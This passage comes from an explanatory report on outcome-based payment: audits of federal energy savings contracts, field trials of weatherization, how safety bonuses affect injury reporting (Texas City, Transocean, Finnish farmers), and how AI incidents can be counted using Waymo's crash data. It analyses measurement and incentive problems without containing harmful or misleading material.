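According to GAO, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found a similar pattern in six years of provider reports. Reported cost savings were about 106% of the guaranteed amount. Only 6% of the reports showed a shortfall, and those shortfalls averaged 17% of the guarantee.

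These figures are weaker evidence of actual savings than they seem, because the proposed and reported savings often use the same stipulated hours and prices. If the parties overestimate how long the lights are on, both figures will be too high but will still match.

GAO looked more closely at 20 projects. Providers had reported savings that met or exceeded the guarantee for 19 of them, but for 14, the reported savings included some that the government didn't receive because of its own actions. At 13 of the 14, the agency hadn't operated or maintained equipment as agreed, and at six it had removed or abandoned some. One agency removed equipment during a sewer upgrade, which eliminated $104,000 of annual savings, about 40% of the savings the provider was still reporting. The Army closed part of a base where the provider had installed equipment in many buildings.

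The contracts generally allowed providers to report savings as if the agency had kept its side of the agreement. Providers also didn't have to measure how much the agency's actions had reduced savings, so agencies didn't always know how much they were losing. It could also be unclear who was responsible for lost savings. At a Justice Department site, a provider found damage to steam equipment it had installed, attributed it to improper operation by the agency's staff, and didn't reduce its reported savings.

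GAO didn't calculate the net effect of all these changes, and some equipment performed better than expected. It also chose the 20 projects for variety, so they aren't a representative sample. The audit therefore shows that reported savings can be wrong by a large amount, but not how wrong they are on average.

### When nobody checks the provider's figures

Other auditors found that agencies had paid contractors despite savings shortfalls they could have noticed. *PBS's $1.7 Billion Energy Savings Performance Contracts Are Not Achieving Energy and Cost Savings* (GSA Office of Inspector General, 2020) examined seven contracts, worth over $1.7 billion, managed by GSA's Public Buildings Service (PBS). Two projects had missed their guaranteed savings by a total of more than $645,000, and PBS had still paid the providers in full.

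One of the two energy savings contracts covered buildings in Silver Spring and New Carrollton, Maryland. The provider had guaranteed savings of $2,701,713 in the first year and had to calculate them from utility bills. The bills showed savings of $2,595,127, 4% less than the guarantee. The Public Buildings Service had the bills but approved the payment without comparing them with the provider's calculations.

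The other project, in Los Angeles, was harder to judge. GSA's energy database showed shortfalls of over $539,000 in three years, while the provider's reports showed none. The inspectors thought PBS should have withheld payments until it found out why the figures differed. Officials replied that they expected the project to make up the shortfall in the current year, but the contract rules don't allow surplus savings in one year to cover a shortfall in another.

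Maintenance savings were even less reliable. Four of the seven projects had claims that were unsupported or too high. In Los Angeles, the provider installed hand dryers that were supposed to save over $69,000 a year, mostly on paper towels. The paper towels stayed in the bathrooms, and PBS never checked whether people used fewer.

PBS policy offered a way to turn such claims into actual savings. If an energy project is supposed to reduce maintenance costs, PBS has to renegotiate its maintenance contract and lower the price. At the Maryland buildings, the provider had guaranteed more than $2 million of maintenance savings over 22 years. Three years in, inspectors found no reduction in the maintenance contract, and PBS couldn't find the original contract.

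PBS had too few people who could do this work. Its national office had two dedicated staff for 23 contracts worth over $2.3 billion, and one regional team said that when the payment period began, it was still learning how to verify savings. Officials failed to observe some or all of the providers' required measurements at six of the seven projects. In the Caribbean, the team relied on the measurements in the provider's own report.

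These seven contracts may not represent federal energy contracts in general, but other agencies have had similar trouble. The Energy Department's inspector general found problems in four contracts, and the department's own review then found more like them, according to Government Executive's *Energy Savings Performance Contracts don’t measure up, IG finds* (2009). Auditors reported from 2013 onwards that the Defense Department wasn't adequately checking its savings. Its oversight later improved, but an audit described in FEDweek's *More Oversight of DoD Energy Saving Projects Needed, IG Says* still called for more.

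A meter makes it possible to catch an overstated saving, but someone still has to compare the reading with the provider's claim and be willing to withhold payment. Having no reading is a bigger problem. An auditor in Maryland could calculate the overpayment to the dollar years later, but it was too late to find out how many towels people would have used without the hand dryers.

### Computer savings in an energy contract

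The Department of Energy later tried to use an energy contract for a project that was mostly about computers. It planned to combine two data centres and replace 5,000 desktop computers with more efficient ones, which would save about $76 million. Only 3% of that, about $2.3 million, would come from using less energy. The rest would come from maintaining less hardware and software and from related savings.

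Staff at the White House budget office questioned whether savings from more efficient computer equipment counted as energy-related and whether so much of the total could come from maintenance. The department postponed the contract in March 2013 and still hadn't signed it when GAO reported in June 2015. The Army had similar plans but waited for the budget office to clarify its position.

Much of the $76 million might have been hard savings, such as cancelled software licences and support contracts. But the law authorises energy savings contracts only for energy savings and benefits ancillary to them. An agency can't make other savings eligible just by adding a metered component to the project.

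### Field trials with household energy bills

Auditors can compare a provider's figures with the bills, but they can't observe how much energy a building would have used without the work. A randomised trial can estimate this. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) reports a trial with about 30,000 Michigan households that appeared to be eligible for the Weatherization Assistance Program, a federal scheme that insulates low-income homes and replaces old furnaces for free.

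The researchers chose some households at random and encouraged them to apply for the improvements, with home visits, phone calls and help with the paperwork. About 6% of these households had the work done, compared with less than 1% of the others. To estimate the effect of the work, they divided the difference in average energy use between the two groups by the difference in participation. For instance, if encouragement raised participation by 5 percentage points and lowered the group's average energy use by 0.75%, the work would have saved 15% in the homes that took part because of the encouragement.

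The work typically cut a home's energy use by 10% to 20%. But it cost about $5,000 per home, roughly twice the value of the energy it saved, and the engineering models used to select the improvements had predicted more than three times the actual savings. The researchers found no significant evidence that families responded to cheaper heating by keeping their homes warmer.

A provider paid 50% of the predicted savings would have earned more than one and a half times what the households actually saved. Basing payment on metered energy use would avoid much of that error, but only with a good estimate of what each home would have used otherwise. A family's energy use also changes when a baby arrives or someone loses a job. The trial could average out such changes across thousands of homes, which isn't possible in a contract for a single home.

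The trial didn't test savings-share contracts, because the programme paid for the work whether or not it saved energy. Installers whose pay depended on savings might have done better work or turned down unpromising homes. Old houses in Michigan also differ from federal offices with professional engineers. Still, the Michigan models looked far less accurate once researchers tested them against bills and a randomly chosen comparison group, which is a good reason to distrust the close match between proposed and reported savings in federal contracts.

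Careless installation could explain part of such a gap. In *Moral Hazard and the Energy Efficiency Gap*, Giraudet, Houde and Maher (2018) tested this using energy bills from a home improvement programme in Florida. They compared work done on different weekdays, expecting workers to be less careful on Fridays. Homes saved significantly less energy when crews did hard-to-inspect work, such as attic insulation and duct sealing, on a Friday rather than another weekday. There was no such difference for work that customers could easily check. The researchers estimated that the Friday effect accounted for 65% of the difference between predicted and actual savings.

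Nobody assigned the jobs to weekdays at random, so Friday's customers may have differed in other ways. But such differences wouldn't easily explain an effect limited to work that was difficult to inspect. The result suggests that a meter on the house doesn't make installers careful if their pay doesn't depend on its readings.

Basing installers' pay on meter readings would help, but one household's energy bill varies too much for other reasons to show whether its insulation has gaps. A utility could instead pay an installer according to average savings across hundreds of homes, or inspect some attics before the crew leaves. Giraudet and colleagues compared inspections with insurance that pays the household if savings fall short. Inspections cost money. Full insurance would give the household less reason to save energy, so the researchers concluded that any insurance should cover only part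 of the shortfall.

### Attempts at revival in 2025 and 2026

Interest in paying for savings has returned, though not all of the new schemes involve savings-share contracts. A Treasury programme prompted the Nextgov/FCW column that called for the return of such contracts in September 2025, but that programme rewards federal employees rather than providers (GSA, 2025). Treasury staff who propose cancelling or shrinking a contract can receive up to 5% of the verified savings, capped at $10,000 per contract.

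An employee reaches that limit with a saving of $200,000, so a $5 million saving earns no more. The baseline is easy to establish because the cancelled contract has a price. GSA checks that the cancellation happened, that the savings are accurate and that they resulted directly from the employee's actions. The announcement describes no similar check on the value of the work the agency gives up. If someone cancels a safety inspection, its price is an immediate hard saving, but any resulting accident may come years later.

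US health-care law addresses a similar conflict. GAO noted in its 2003 study that the law restricts arrangements in which hospitals pay doctors a share of cost savings, because lower spending can conflict with good care.

The Pentagon has gone further towards a true savings-share contract. In September 2026, its Chief Digital and AI Office began a pilot with Red Cell Partners that pays AI vendors only for the costs they eliminate, according to an opinion column in FedScoop, *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results*. The pilot is too recent to have results. Red Cell, which has an interest in the idea, has published an example of how such a contract might work. In it, a vendor uses AI to do $62 million of audit support for the Air Force for $24.8 million. The vendor receives 30% of the $37.2 million reduction, or about $11 million.

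Red Cell Partners says the government would save the remaining $26 million annually, but it gives the vendor's $11 million as a total for the whole contract. The two amounts can be added only if they cover the same period. The baseline is otherwise simple, because the Air Force knows what it pays for the existing contracts. It is much harder to tell whether the cheaper service is equivalent, because an audit that misses more errors may look just as good until somebody discovers what it missed.

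Most federal AI purchases don't work this way. The FedScoop column criticises a new agreement between GSA and OpenAI that charges agencies by the token, a small unit of text. The vendor earns more when a task uses more tokens, much as a chemical supplier paid by the pound earned more when a factory used more paint. The columnist, a former Defense Department official, hadn't found any agreement that priced access to a model by the results it produced.

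Other recent policies promote payment for results without requiring anyone to calculate savings. GSA has asked consulting firms to move to outcome-linked contracts, according to ExecutiveGov. The executive order of April 2026 favours fixed prices, which let the provider keep whatever it saves. Faegre Drinker's *Agencies Directed to Limit Cost-Type Contracting and Increase Reliance on Performance-Based Considerations* (2026) notes that earlier administrations tried similar policies with mixed results.

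## What happened when workplaces paid for low accident counts

Unlike a building's electricity use, which a meter records automatically, a workplace injury usually enters the records only if the worker reports it and the employer writes it down. Even so, some companies pay bonuses to workers or managers when few injuries are recorded, some ask contractors for their injury rates before hiring them, and many insurers charge less to firms with few claims. These arrangements are the closest industrial equivalent to paying a provider for avoided incidents, and they can reward people for hiding injuries as well as for preventing them.

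### Fewer accidents or fewer reports

Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and its workers report 60 of them. After the factory introduces a bonus for low counts, reports fall to 48. The factory pays the same bonus whether injuries fell to 80 and workers still report 60% of them, or injuries stayed at 100 and workers now report only 48%.

A bonus for low accident counts gives people a reason to report a smaller share of injuries than before, so reports can fall by more than injuries do. Underreporting wouldn't matter much if that share stayed constant. If workers always reported 60% of injuries, a 20% fall in reports would still mean a 20% fall in injuries.

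To find out which has happened, investigators can search medical records for injuries missing from the employer's log. Researchers often lack access to these records, according to experts cited in GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). The method also misses untreated injuries.

Another approach is to compare minor injuries with severe ones, which are harder to hide. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviews 20 US studies, including Rosenman's survey of Michigan workers with diagnosed repetitive strain injuries. In that survey, 74% of workers hadn't claimed compensation, compared with 25% of those who had missed more than seven consecutive days of work. If a bonus reduces reports of cuts and sprains but not of broken legs, workers are probably hiding some of the minor injuries.

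A larger fall in serious injuries than in minor ones suggests a real improvement. *Twenty years of work-related injury and illness among union carpenters* (2013) reports that in Washington State, claims involving only medical treatment fell by 62%, while claims for lost working time fell by 77%. Hiding injuries probably doesn't explain that difference, although employers can keep some injuries from becoming lost-time claims by offering light duties. Severe injuries are also rarer, so the comparison needs a longer record.

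Anonymous surveys let workers admit to unreported injuries without losing a bonus or a job. Across Kyung and colleagues' 20 studies, between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses. The range is wide partly because the studies asked different questions. The 91% figure is for nursing-home workers who hadn't claimed compensation for low back pain, while the 20% figure is for carpenters who had never told an employer about an injury.

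### Evidence on bonuses and punishments

GAO distinguishes rate-based programmes, which reward low numbers of reported injuries, from behaviour-based ones, which reward actions such as suggesting a safety improvement. It estimated from a survey that 22% of US manufacturers had a rate-based programme in 2010 and 14% had a behaviour-based one. Nearly three-quarters of the manufacturers with rate-based programmes rewarded workers for having no reported injuries, so workers could lose the whole reward over a single report.

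GAO searched a decade of peer-reviewed US research and found only two studies that tested whether safety rewards suppress injury reporting, though many people assume researchers have shown that they do. Neither study found an effect. Only one, by Brown and colleagues, covered rate-based rewards, and it relied on the impressions of nurses in two states about how often people at their workplaces reported injuries. The other covered behaviour-based programmes.

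Three other studies found that injury rates fell under incentive programmes. Two of them combined behaviour-based and rate-based rewards, so they can't show which type worked. The third, a 2002 study by Hinze, found a reduction with behaviour-based rewards but not with rate-based ones. None of the three measured how much of the fall came from reduced reporting.

GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and officials, several of whom thought rate-based rewards could discourage workers from reporting injuries, particularly when an injury is easy to hide, the reward is large and the whole team loses it if one member is hurt. Their reasoning is plausible and fits what contract theory predicts about manipulation, but their opinions don't measure the effect on reporting.

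*Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (2013) provides better evidence about punishments. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues anonymously surveyed 1,020 apprentices at training schools in the Chicago and St. Louis areas, and 85% of those they approached took part. Where employers disciplined injured workers or threatened to, 24% of apprentices said colleagues reported injuries always or most of the time, compared with 48% elsewhere.

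On sites that rewarded individual workers, 56% of apprentices said that colleagues usually reported injuries, compared with 45% on other sites. This is evidence against the idea that prizes always discourage reporting. But employers that offered prizes were also more likely to coach workers on safety, and they may have been better managers in other ways. One apprentice thought that prizes made people work more carefully, while another described crews hiding injuries to earn a bonus at 100 days.

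The evidence that punishment suppresses reports is therefore stronger than the evidence that rewards do. GAO also cited a study by Morantz and Mas of a large retail chain, where drug testing after accidents appeared to discourage reports of minor injuries. A contract that fines a provider for each reported incident is probably more like these policies than like a prize.

Clients can create similar pressure when they choose contractors. GAO estimated that 38% of manufacturers whose potential clients had asked for their injury rates had rate-based programmes, compared with 13% of those whose clients hadn't asked. The requests may have led manufacturers to adopt the programmes, but large manufacturers were much more likely than small ones to have them, and clients may ask large firms more often.

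Comparing contractors by injury rate can also favour those that underreport injuries. *Reasons for Not Reporting* (2013) describes research by Probst and colleagues at 37 construction companies. Underreporting was significantly higher at companies with a poor safety climate, where employees saw safety as a low priority. Some of the best records may therefore belong to companies where workers are afraid to report injuries.

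### Insurance discounts for Finnish farmers

Experience rating raises or lowers an insurance premium according to the customer's own claims. Rautiainen, Ledolter and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Premium Discount on Workers' Compensation Claims in Agriculture in Finland*, studied a simple version. From July 1997, self-employed farmers earned a discount of 10% on their compulsory accident insurance for each year without a claim, up to a maximum of 50%. A claim reduced the discount by ten percentage points. For most farmers, a claim therefore cost between €50 and €100 in lost discounts over the following years.

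The researchers had records of 132,134 claims from 1990 to 2003. They modelled the seasonal pattern and three earlier policy changes, then tested whether the monthly claim rate shifted when the discount began.

| Days of disability | Claims, 1990–2003 | Change after the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,296 | −16% |
| 1–6 | 17,043 | −14% |
| 7–13 | 36,735 | −20% |
| 14–29 | 32,436 | −8% |
| 30–89 | 23,542 | None |
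| 90–364 | 6,738 | −12%, not significant |
| 365 or more | 1,344 | +18%, not significant |
| All claims | 132,134 | −10% |

The researchers had said that a drop in minor injuries alone would suggest underreporting. That is roughly what they found, since claims for a month or more of disability didn't change significantly.

But underreporting doesn't explain the whole drop in claims. A farmer who is off work for ten days would normally lose money by hiding the injury, because a claim pays much more than the discount is worth. Yet claims of that length fell more than any others. Rautiainen and colleagues concluded that the discount may also have prevented some injuries.

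Rautiainen's *Injuries and Occupational Diseases in Agriculture in Finland*, the doctoral thesis behind the study, acknowledges that this argument assumes farmers knew how little the discount was worth. The thesis found no sign that farmers had moved their claims to other insurance. But if the discount had made farms generally safer, claims for one to three months of disability should also have fallen, and there were enough of these claims for a 10% drop to be visible.

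The overall result is less certain than the number of claims suggests. The 10% fall is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which doesn't allow for the possibility that the discount increased claims. The study had no comparison group, and the number of insured farmers fell by half while it ran, so those who remained may have differed from those who left.

Farmers also decide for themselves whether to claim, while an employer can pressure its staff not to. In Lipscomb and colleagues' survey of apprentices, 15% knew of coworkers who had used private health insurance for a work injury. Almost a third of those apprentices said one reason was to keep the employer's premiums low. Premiums can therefore keep injuries out of the compensation records without preventing them, although the survey doesn't show how often this happens.

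A later systematic review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, found only two suitable studies of economic incentives, the Finnish one and a study by Gregersen at a transport company. Gregersen compared groups of workers before and after the change and found that incentives did reduce accidents. Overall, the review found limited evidence of a small to moderate benefit.

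### The Texas City explosion

Even an accurate injury count can mislead a client about the risk of a disaster. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. According to GAO, the refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to set up an independent review. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's US refineries. According to Uchenna Izundu of the *Oil & Gas Journal*, the panel's central finding was that BP had greatly improved its personal injury rates and mistaken this for evidence of acceptable process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions of hazardous materials.

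Personal injuries and process accidents have largely different causes, so handing out gloves, for example, does nothing to prevent a refinery explosion. A worker slips on a wet floor or cuts a hand because he isn't wearing gloves, and a supervisor can often see the danger and correct it the same day. A refinery usually explodes after several protections fail together. A gauge may give a false reading, an alarm may not sound and a relief system may be too small, perhaps after years of postponed maintenance.

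The two kinds of safety also compete for money and attention. Suppose a refinery has 100 minor injuries a year, costing $10,000 each, and a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion explosion. Its managers run a campaign that cuts minor injuries to 80, but they postpone maintenance, which raises the chance of an explosion to 2%. The expected cost of minor injuries falls by $200,000 a year, while the expected cost of explosions rises by $10 million. In the 98% of years without an explosion, the only visible change is a 20% drop in minor injuries.

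The panel's findings at the other refineries support this explanation. The panel found that all five refineries had tolerated serious deviations from safe operating practices, according to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions at BP's U.S. Refineries*. Only Texas City had a disaster that year. A client that paid for each refinery without an explosion would have paid for four with similar faults.

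It is harder to say whether the bonuses contributed to the explosion. They may have directed managers' attention towards minor injuries, but BP was also under other pressures. GAO noted the panel's finding that workers at Texas City feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions, and such fear can stop workers from reporting faulty equipment as well as injuries.

### Transocean's safety bonuses for 2010

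On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, nine of them employees of Transocean, the rig's owner. It also caused the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that Holmström cites. A year later, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by certain statistical measures. Barr (2011) objected in *Bonuses come first at Transocean* that the statistics ignored the deaths.

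Transocean (2011) explained in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that deaths counted toward executives' bonuses. But deaths had very little influence. Safety determined a quarter of executives' target bonuses, and two measures contributed equally to the safety score.

| | Injury rate | Potential severity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target for 2010 | 0.73 | 38.0 |
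| Result (lower is better) | 0.74 | 35.4 |
| Payout under the formula | 95.2% | 134.8% |
| Payout after the directors intervened | 0% | 134.8% |

The injury rate was the number of cases per 200,000 hours worked. A death counted as one case, the same as an injury that needed more than first aid. If a company's employees work 40 million hours a year, a rate of 0.74 means 148 cases, and nine deaths add only 0.045 to the rate.

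The potential severity rate was meant to measure how bad each incident could have been. A manager responsible for the rig scored each incident from 1, for a possible first-aid case, to 30, for a possible death, and the company reviewed the scores. As Transocean describes it, the score applies to the incident and not to each victim, so an explosion that killed 11 people would apparently score the same as a falling tool that could have killed one. At 40 million hours, 30 points add 0.15 to the rate, while Transocean beat its target by 2.6.

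The formula produced a safety payout of 115% of the target. The directors' compensation committee then cut the injury-rate part to zero because of the deaths, as chief executive Steve Newman had recommended, which lowered the safety payout to 67.4% of the target. Two financial measures paid nothing that year, so safety still provided more than a third of the executives' annual bonuses under the plan. Newman's bonus was $374,062, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). By the plan's weights, about $140,000 of that was for safety.

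Transocean had also reported its "best-ever" injury rate for 2009, when four of its employees died in accidents. The committee cancelled the executives' entire bonuses for that year, and in 2008 it had cancelled the safety part, largely because of deaths. It therefore overruled its formula three years in a row.

The directors could use their discretion to correct some of the formula's mistakes, but only after people had died. An outside provider might also refuse a contract that let the client cancel payment afterwards, unless the two had a long relationship to protect.

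### Rewards for reports, audits and early warnings

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, prefers behaviour-based rewards. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists some that it suggests, including modest rewards for safety ideas and a party when everyone has completed training. In 2011 OSHA banned rewards for low injury rates from its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt well-run sites from routine inspections. Officials in one region estimated that almost 20% of their participants weren't complying.

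Some evidence supports rewarding safe behaviour. Besides Hinze's study, *Evaluating the effects of safety incentives on worker safety behavior control* cites earlier research in which incentives led to safer behaviour. Money worked better than other rewards in most of these studies, but its effect faded over time. Observers can check behaviour such as wearing a harness without relying on workers' reports, though safer behaviour doesn't prove that accidents fell.

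Paying for reports of hazards and near misses removes the reason to hide them, but the number of reports then becomes useless as a measure of safety. If reports double, the site may have become more dangerous, or workers may be reporting more of what they see. Workers could also submit trivial reports to collect the reward. A client can deal with this by paying only for reports of hazards that it verifies and fixes, which requires someone to inspect them.

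Independent audits can make injury counts more reliable. In 2009 OSHA began interviewing workers and comparing employers' injury logs with medical records. By October 2011 it had inspected 264 worksites, and almost half had made errors that would have affected their injury rates. The most common errors were fairly minor, such as the wrong number of days off work.

These audits don't show whether checking the records makes bonuses for low counts safe to use. OSHA hadn't chosen the sites to represent the country, and its inspectors didn't consistently consider incentive programmes. Medical records also miss injuries that workers never had treated. About a third of the injured apprentices in Lipscomb and colleagues' survey had never sought treatment for a work injury.

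Leading indicators are measures that should change before accident counts do, such as the number of overdue equipment tests or workers' ratings of how seriously managers take safety. After the Texas City refinery explosion, the Chemical Safety Board called on BP to use new indicators of safety performance, according to its *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*.

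Researchers have mostly tested such indicators against ordinary injuries. GAO found 21 studies of safety culture, and 16 of them linked a good culture to safer behaviour, fewer injuries or better reporting. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a newer study of 1,203 Ethiopian construction workers, found that workers who reported a poor safety climate had about 50% higher odds of a recent injury. But it surveyed each worker only once, so some may have rated the climate poorly because they had been hurt.

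Testing whether an indicator predicts refinery explosions would take far more data. Engineers can sometimes rely on knowledge of the equipment instead. They know, for example, that a relief valve that sticks during a test won't release pressure in an emergency. This is a good reason to pay for tests of critical equipment, but a provider could still neglect anything the tests don't cover. Transocean's potential severity rate resembled a leading indicator because it scored what might have happened, but the executives still received their highest safety payout from it in the year of the explosion.

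### Insurers that inspect

Insurers can also reward precautions directly. Eskola's (2015) Finnish actuarial thesis compares premiums based on an employer's accident record with discounts for documented safety procedures. The discounts avoid the reporting problem, but an employer can document a procedure that nobody follows, so the insurer has to check.

Since the nineteenth century, boiler insurers such as Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, have sent engineers to inspect the boilers they insure. Suppose an explosion would cost the insurer $2 million and each boiler has a one-in-1,000 chance of exploding each year. If a $500 inspection halves that chance, it saves the insurer $1,000 on average, so the insurer has a reason to pay for it. As under a fixed-fee contract, the insurer keeps what it saves, and nobody has to calculate the savings.

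An insurer with 50,000 such boilers would expect 50 explosions a year without inspections and 25 with them, so it could soon see whether the inspections worked. Inspectors also have less reason to overlook a crack when their employer will pay for the explosion. An insurer of AI developers would have the same motive to inspect carefully, but no comparable record of accidents to learn from.

Boiler explosions became much rarer, but it is hard to tell how much insurers contributed. Engineering codes, better materials and state inspection laws arrived over the same period. Insurers also have alternatives to inspection, such as raising premiums or excluding the most dangerous risks.

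Insurers' financial incentive to prevent losses stops at the policy limit. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded, Transocean had $950 million of excess liability insurance, while the spill cost BP alone tens of billions of dollars.

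## What can be counted about AI incidents

Boiler insurers learned from experience because they covered thousands of similar boilers and explosions were easy to notice. A few AI systems now have a comparable record. For most others, nobody publishes how much people use them or how often they go wrong, and the worst harms researchers worry about have never happened.

To estimate how many incidents a safety measure prevented, the parties need to know how much people used the system (its exposure), how many incidents that much use would have caused without the measure, and how many actually occurred.

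| Harm | Exposure | Incidents expected without the measure | How incidents come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and observable, such as car crashes | Miles driven | Human drivers' crash rate | Operators must report them |
| Rare and serious, such as break-ins by AI agents | Usually confidential | No agreed estimate | The developer, a victim or a journalist reveals them |
| Catastrophic and without precedent | No agreed unit | No record | None has happened |

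### Self-driving cars and human drivers

The best evidence comes from Waymo's taxis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the company's latest peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million miles that its cars drove with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025. The human benchmark came from police reports and mileage data for the same types of road and vehicle in the same places.

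Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, airbag deployments or suspected serious injuries than human drivers did. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). They did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of 11 types of crash.

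Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes the company's results from more than 220 million miles as peer-reviewed, but the journal article covers only 56.7 million miles, and the later figures merely apply the same methods. Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, and the other counts in the table are calculated from those.

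| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Avoided | Avoided, allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 55 | 49–57 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 357 | 337–374 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 841 | 812–867 |

The last column gives 95% intervals that treat the human rate as exact and account only for chance variation in Waymo's count. They are narrow because the improvement is large. Waymo could easily have had one serious crash or eight instead of three, but human drivers would have had about 58, so the number avoided would hardly change. Kalra and Paddock's very long test distances were for cars only 20% better than human drivers.

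The estimated human crash rate affects the result much more than luck does. People don't report many crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the estimate of how many injury crashes human drivers would have had drops from 1,024 to about 700, and the number avoided drops from 841 to about 510. The adjustment is reasonable, but the 32% figure is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary between cities. If a client paid for each injury crash avoided, this assumption would account for about 40% of the bill.

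Deaths are still too rare to compare. Waymo's cars have now driven close to the 275 million miles that the rule of three requires. But the rule assumes no deaths, and a Waymo car has been involved in at least one fatal crash, though it was stopped at a red light at the time. The company says it doesn't yet have enough miles to report deaths separately.

### An independent check

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reached a similar result by a different method. They used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They decided that a person would have reported a crash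 in which an airbag deployed, but probably not one in which someone complained of pain but left the scene.

Teoh and colleagues kept 22% of the crashes, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. The Waymo cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, but with only 64 crashes, chance alone means the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The study had been submitted to a journal but had not yet passed peer review when it was released in July 2026.

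Results varied widely between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures can both be right because they cover different periods and kinds of crash. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may partly reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police. The parties to a contract for that city would have to choose one measure, and their choice would greatly affect the payment.

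### Disputes about the comparison

Self-driving cars often crash with nobody inside, which lowers the share of their crashes that injure someone. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that covers every company filing federal reports, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28% of those involving self-driving cars injured someone, as did 66% of those involving human drivers. Excluding empty vehicles raises the self-driving figure to 44%, so emptiness explains about 42% of the gap. Trips with passengers may also differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

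Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags in its cars deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the cars crash as often as human drivers do and have fewer injuries only because fewer people are on board, but it doesn't show that all the avoided injuries came from better driving.

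The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo stayed off freeways during the IIHS study, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. The results therefore can't be extended to freeway driving.

Critics also object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average human driver. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, notes that the average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features. Waymo defends the average as the right benchmark for measuring its effect on current road safety. It also cites an insurance study, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than vehicles overall and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore seems to make little difference. A separate rate for sober drivers can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk.

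The New York non-profit Open Plans and researchers at Hunter College compared Waymo's cars with professional drivers. They found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars but 1.5 times the rate of crashes causing serious injury or death. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, objects that a third of the statistical case rests on one crash in San Francisco, in which a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars stopped at a red light, killed someone in one of them and pushed that car into an empty Waymo. In a note published by Gothamist, the Hunter College researchers cite discrepancies in the city's data on serious crashes.

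Both sides count crashes regardless of fault, which avoids arguments about blame but makes a small total very sensitive to other people's driving. The counts also leave out harms that don't involve a collision. Streetsblog USA mentions Waymo cars that passed school buses, blocked emergency vehicles or parked in bike lanes.

### Mileage, a human baseline and compulsory reports

These disputes are about details of an estimate that is possible only because the researchers had three kinds of data.

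Waymo is the only operator that voluntarily publishes its mileage. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company without knowing how far the vehicles had driven, so the counts don't show how safe they were.

Without mileage data, Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of their frequency. In serious rear-end collisions, self-driving cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The comparison shows how self-driving cars tend to crash, but not whether they crash more or less often than people, because an operator could halve its crashes of every type without changing the mix.

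The human baseline comes from police reports and official estimates of miles driven, which US states already collected for other purposes. Waymo adjusts the baseline for the parts of each city where its cars drive, since busy districts have more crashes per mile. It can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

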